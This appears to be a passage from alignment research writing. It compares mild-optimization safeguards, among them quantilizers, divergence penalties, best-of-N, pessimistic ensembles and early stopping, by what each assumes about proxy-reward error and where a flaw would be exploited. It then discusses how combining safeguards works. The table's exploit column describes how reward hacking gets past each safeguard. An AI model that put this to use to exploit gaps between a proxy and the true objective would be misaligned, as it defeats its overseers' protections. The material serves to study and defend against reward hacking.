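| Method | What it limits | What it assumes about the error | What it gives up | Where a flaw would be exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative boundary | The options the AI may choose | Small for every option inside the boundary | Better options outside | At the edge of a badly drawn boundary |
| Quantilizer | How much likelier any action can become | Hidden costs are low on average under the trusted distribution, and U doesn't greatly understate V | Most of the benefit of the very best actions | Bad actions that the trusted distribution makes too common |
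| χ² penalty | Large increases in probability | U and V are correlated under the original policy | Larger gains, since the safest settings change little | Rare answers that the estimate of the penalty misses |
| Rényi penalty | Large increases in probability | The proxy's tails are not too heavy | Some high-scoring answers | Errors that lower V without an extreme U |
| Best-of-N with a small N | The number of answers compared | Small on average for ordinary answers | Good answers that are rare | A few badly overrated answers |
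| Pessimistic ensemble | The scores of disputed answers | Differs between the reward models | Good but unfamiliar answers | Mistakes that all the models share |
| Envelope sampling | Errors in the judge | V and the corrected judge are both close to the original judge | Expert time and usually an extra training run | Outputs that only the corrected judge overrates |
| Early stopping or a smaller model | Total optimization or capability | Does serious harm only beyond the limit | Improvements beyond the limit | Any serious error within reach before the limit |

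Arbital recommends combining a small, achievable goal, a penalty for side effects and a mild way of optimizing, so that each can compensate for flaws in the others. As with an ensemble, combining safeguards helps only to the extent that they fail in different situations. For example, a quantilizer whose trusted distribution comes from a language model gets little extra protection from a KL penalty tied to the same model, because both treat whatever that model often does as safe.
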